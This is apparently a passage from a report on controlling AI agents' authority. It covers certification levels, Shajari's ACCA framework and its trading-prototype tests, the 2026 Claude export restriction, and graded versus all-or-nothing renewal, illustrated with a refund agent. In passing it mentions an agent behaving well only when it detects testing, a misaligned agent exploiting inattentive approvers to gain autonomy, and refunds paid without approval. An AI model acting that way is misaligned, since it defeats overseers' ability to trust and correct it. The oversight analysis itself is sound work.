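Feng and colleagues also offer an early idea for measuring an agent's level, but report no trial of it. The agent first works alone, and then a person gives it more and more help until it reaches a pass mark. The amount of help it needed determines its level. This partly measures skill. For example, an agent that pays refunds without asking anyone and gets too many wrong would fail when working alone, but might pass once an employee checks its payments. It could then earn level 4 without having shown that it would wait for approval. A test for a certificate should count how often the agent acts without permission, though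 a payment system that rejects unapproved refunds would give stronger assurance than any such count.

### Authority recalculated from current evidence

A certificate stays the same until someone applies for a new one. In November 2026, Shajari proposed Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), which recalculates an agent's authority when relevant evidence or conditions change. It works in six steps:

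1. The *principal*, the person or organization that authorizes the agent, sets a ceiling on its authority.
2. Software selects the evidence that is both valid (still an accurate record) and applicable (relevant to current conditions).
3. The selected evidence supports *claims*, such as that the agent can safely trade on its own.
4. A policy determines how much authority those claims justify.
5. Software calculates the agent's *effective authority*, which can never exceed the ceiling.
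6. If the result differs from the previous one, the software raises a version number, which Shajari calls the *authority epoch*.

The calculation in step 5 is

effective authority = F(A, X, E\*, C, P),

where A is the ceiling, X the current state of the agent and its surroundings, E\* the valid and applicable evidence, C the claims and P the policy.

The version number matters when time passes between approving an action and carrying it out. In Shajari's example, the system approves a trading order under version 41 and puts it in a queue. Before the order reaches the broker, new evidence leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit, and the version becomes 42. Suppose the order was for $8,000, the old limit was $10,000 and the new one is $1,000. A program that checked only for approval would send the order, but ACCA compares the two version numbers and blocks it. The agent may be able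 to resubmit the order, but it would have to meet the new limit. The same policy produced both limits, and the second was lower because the evidence no longer supported the first.

One version number covers all of the agent's authority, so the system would also refuse a queued order for $500 until it reapproved that order. The check has to come at the last point where the system can still stop the trade, because a new version number cannot undo an order that an outside broker has irrevocably accepted.

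The refund agent would face the same problem if the lab held its payments until evening. Suppose the agent approves an $80 refund at 10 a.m. and tells the customer the money is on its way. At noon, an alarm leads the lab to cut the refund cap to $50. The evening check correctly blocks the payment, which makes the agent's statement to the customer false. The agent should describe refunds as pending until the money leaves, and an employee should review blocked payments the same day.

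### What the trading tests cover

Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading program and ran 48 tests of its trading rules, all of which passed. They covered six kinds of situation:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to trade options, or a derivative missing from its permissions | The system refuses before the order reaches the broker |
| A new model replaces the one that the evidence covers | The agent's authority shrinks |
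| The market leaves normal conditions, then returns | The order limit falls from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading stops; both recover later |
| Two policies receive the same evidence | One allows $1,000 and no live trading, the other $5,000 with live trading |
| The dashboard's visual theme changes | The agent's authority stays the same |
| An order carries an old version number | The system refuses it without contacting the broker |

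Shrinking the agent's authority after a model change is milder than suspending it, as Narayanan and Nagaraj propose. The test with two policies shows that evidence alone cannot determine how much an agent should be allowed to do. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, as the authorizing official does in a federal agency.

The tests show that the prototype follows its own rules in one domain, with a simulated broker. In the test of the old version number, the order went straight to the checkpoint without passing through the queue from the example. The tests did not include a comparison with other systems that update permissions continuously. Shajari designed the framework, the prototype and the tests, and has pending patent applications on aspects of the work.

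The tests also fed each change directly into the software. A real system would first have to detect that the market had changed, and the agent would keep its old authority until then. Even after detecting a change, the system re-evaluates only the evidence that somebody has linked to that kind of change. Another gap, which Shajari acknowledges, is that an agent that recognizes when it is being tested could produce valid and applicable results that still overstate how well it behaves in real use.

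A lab could apply the main idea without this software by recording what evidence supports each permission and what happens when that support disappears. For the refund agent, the record might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Authority if the support is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized refunds stay below 1 in 1,000 | Enough recent audits of the current configuration | An employee approves refunds above $50 |
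| The AI grader catches most violations | Planted violations, repeated after each model change | Reviewers stop relying on the grader, and people audit more conversations |
| The agent handles the retailer's current customers well | Audits of each kind of customer | An employee approves refunds for any kind without enough audits |
| The payment cap works | A daily attempt to refund $101 on a dummy account | The agent prepares refunds but cannot pay them |

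### Two Claude models withdrawn and restored

In June 2026 the US government restricted two models that were already in use. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that an export control directive on June 12 suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it would have to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. On June 30 the company announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and said it would begin restoring access the next day.

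Little is public about why the government lifted the limits. The Commerce Department did so after reviewing national security concerns, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions after Anthropic*. The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) adds that enhanced safeguards had addressed national security and cybersecurity concerns. The government does not appear to have published which safeguards it required, what tests they passed or what standard it applied.

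Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the models became safer, the original concern was mistaken, or the government decided to accept the risk. The reason matters because if new safeguards justified the models' return, a later failure of those safeguards should reopen the decision. A lab that restores a suspended agent should likewise record its reason, so that reviewers can tell whether later evidence undermines it.

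The directive restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone in response, probably because it had no reliable way to separate its customers by nationality at short notice. A partial restriction works only if software can already enforce it. The refund lab should therefore build and test a mode in which the agent can prepare refunds but not pay them, well before that mode is needed.

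### All-or-nothing renewal and graded authority

A reviewer who can restrict an agent, as well as renew or stop it, can act on much weaker evidence of a fault. Suppose stopping the refund agent for a month would cost the retailer $50,000 in extra staff, and leaving a faulty agent running would cost $200,000. If the only other choice is to renew it, stopping the agent makes sense only when the chance of a fault is above 25%. Suppose the reviewer can also lower the refund cap, which would cost $10,000 and prevent three-quarters of the damage. Lowering the cap is better than a full renewal once the chance of a fault exceeds about 7%.

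The extra option can also delay a necessary stop. In this example, stopping the agent is better than lowering the cap only when the chance of a fault is above 80%. If the lower cap prevented only 40% of the damage, that threshold would be 33%, so a reviewer who overestimated the cap's effect could leave a dangerous agent running. A lower cap also does nothing about some failures, such as disclosing a customer's address.

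All-or-nothing renewal gives the lab a strong reason to collect its evidence on time, especially if the approval lapses by default. But it also gives the lab a reason not to look too hard for failures, because one more failure might get the agent shut down. Under graded authority, a bad finding does less harm to the lab, which can also regain the authority the agent lost. However, a lab may get used to running the agent with reduced authority and never fix the fault, so a reduced approval should have its own end date.

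Earning authority back requires enough evidence. Eide and Holt propose that a robot earn a degree of independence for one task at one site after at least 400 supervised hours, with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, among other conditions. That allows one intervention in 400 hours, and a robot that needs help twice as often as permitted would still have a 41% chance of meeting this limit. Eide and Holt describe their numbers as proposals that need testing. Their rule about where evidence counts is more useful. Under that rule, a good record in a hospital or care home does not qualify a robot for private homes. By the same reasoning, a good record with consumers should not qualify the refund agent to serve businesses.

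Authority can also change too often. Suppose the lab lowers the cap after any month with six or more unauthorized refunds in 6,000 audits, and restores it after any month with fewer. The lab would then lower the cap in about one month in 12 for an agent with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit. For an agent exactly at the limit, it would change the cap in about half of all months. A stricter condition for restoring the cap, such as no more than six failures in the next 12,000 audits, would prevent most of these changes, because an agent at the limit would rarely meet it. Shajari similarly suggests that authority may need to fall faster than it rises.

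For customers, graded authority is usually much better than a shutdown, but it requires staff to approve some of the agent's actions. If the agent pays refunds in 1,200 of its 2,000 daily conversations and each approval takes two minutes, the retailer needs 40 hours of staff time a day, or five full-time employees. If it can spare only one, either customers wait or that employee approves each refund in 24 seconds. The lab would then have avoided rubber-stamping at the renewal but caused it in the refund approvals. Feng and colleagues list meaningless approval as an unsolved problem for level 4 agents, and warn that a misaligned agent could exploit inattentive users to gain more autonomy.

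Reviewers can rubber-stamp partial renewals too, for instance by choosing the middle option every time. To check that reviewers are reading closely, the lab could occasionally, before asking for the real decision, give them a renewal file with a planted flaw, such as a missing week of audits, and see whether they sign it.

The lab can also have software make the first cut to the agent's authority when a measurement crosses a preset limit, so that nobody has to choose between upsetting customers and ignoring a warning. A named person would have to approve any increase. But Shajari points out that an attacker could trigger repeated cuts to disrupt the service. If complaints alone could lower the refund cap, a few dozen false ones might be enough. For ordinary errors, the lab should therefore count only confirmed failures. A credible report that the agent is disclosing customers' data, however,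 is serious enough to justify a temporary restriction while people investigate.
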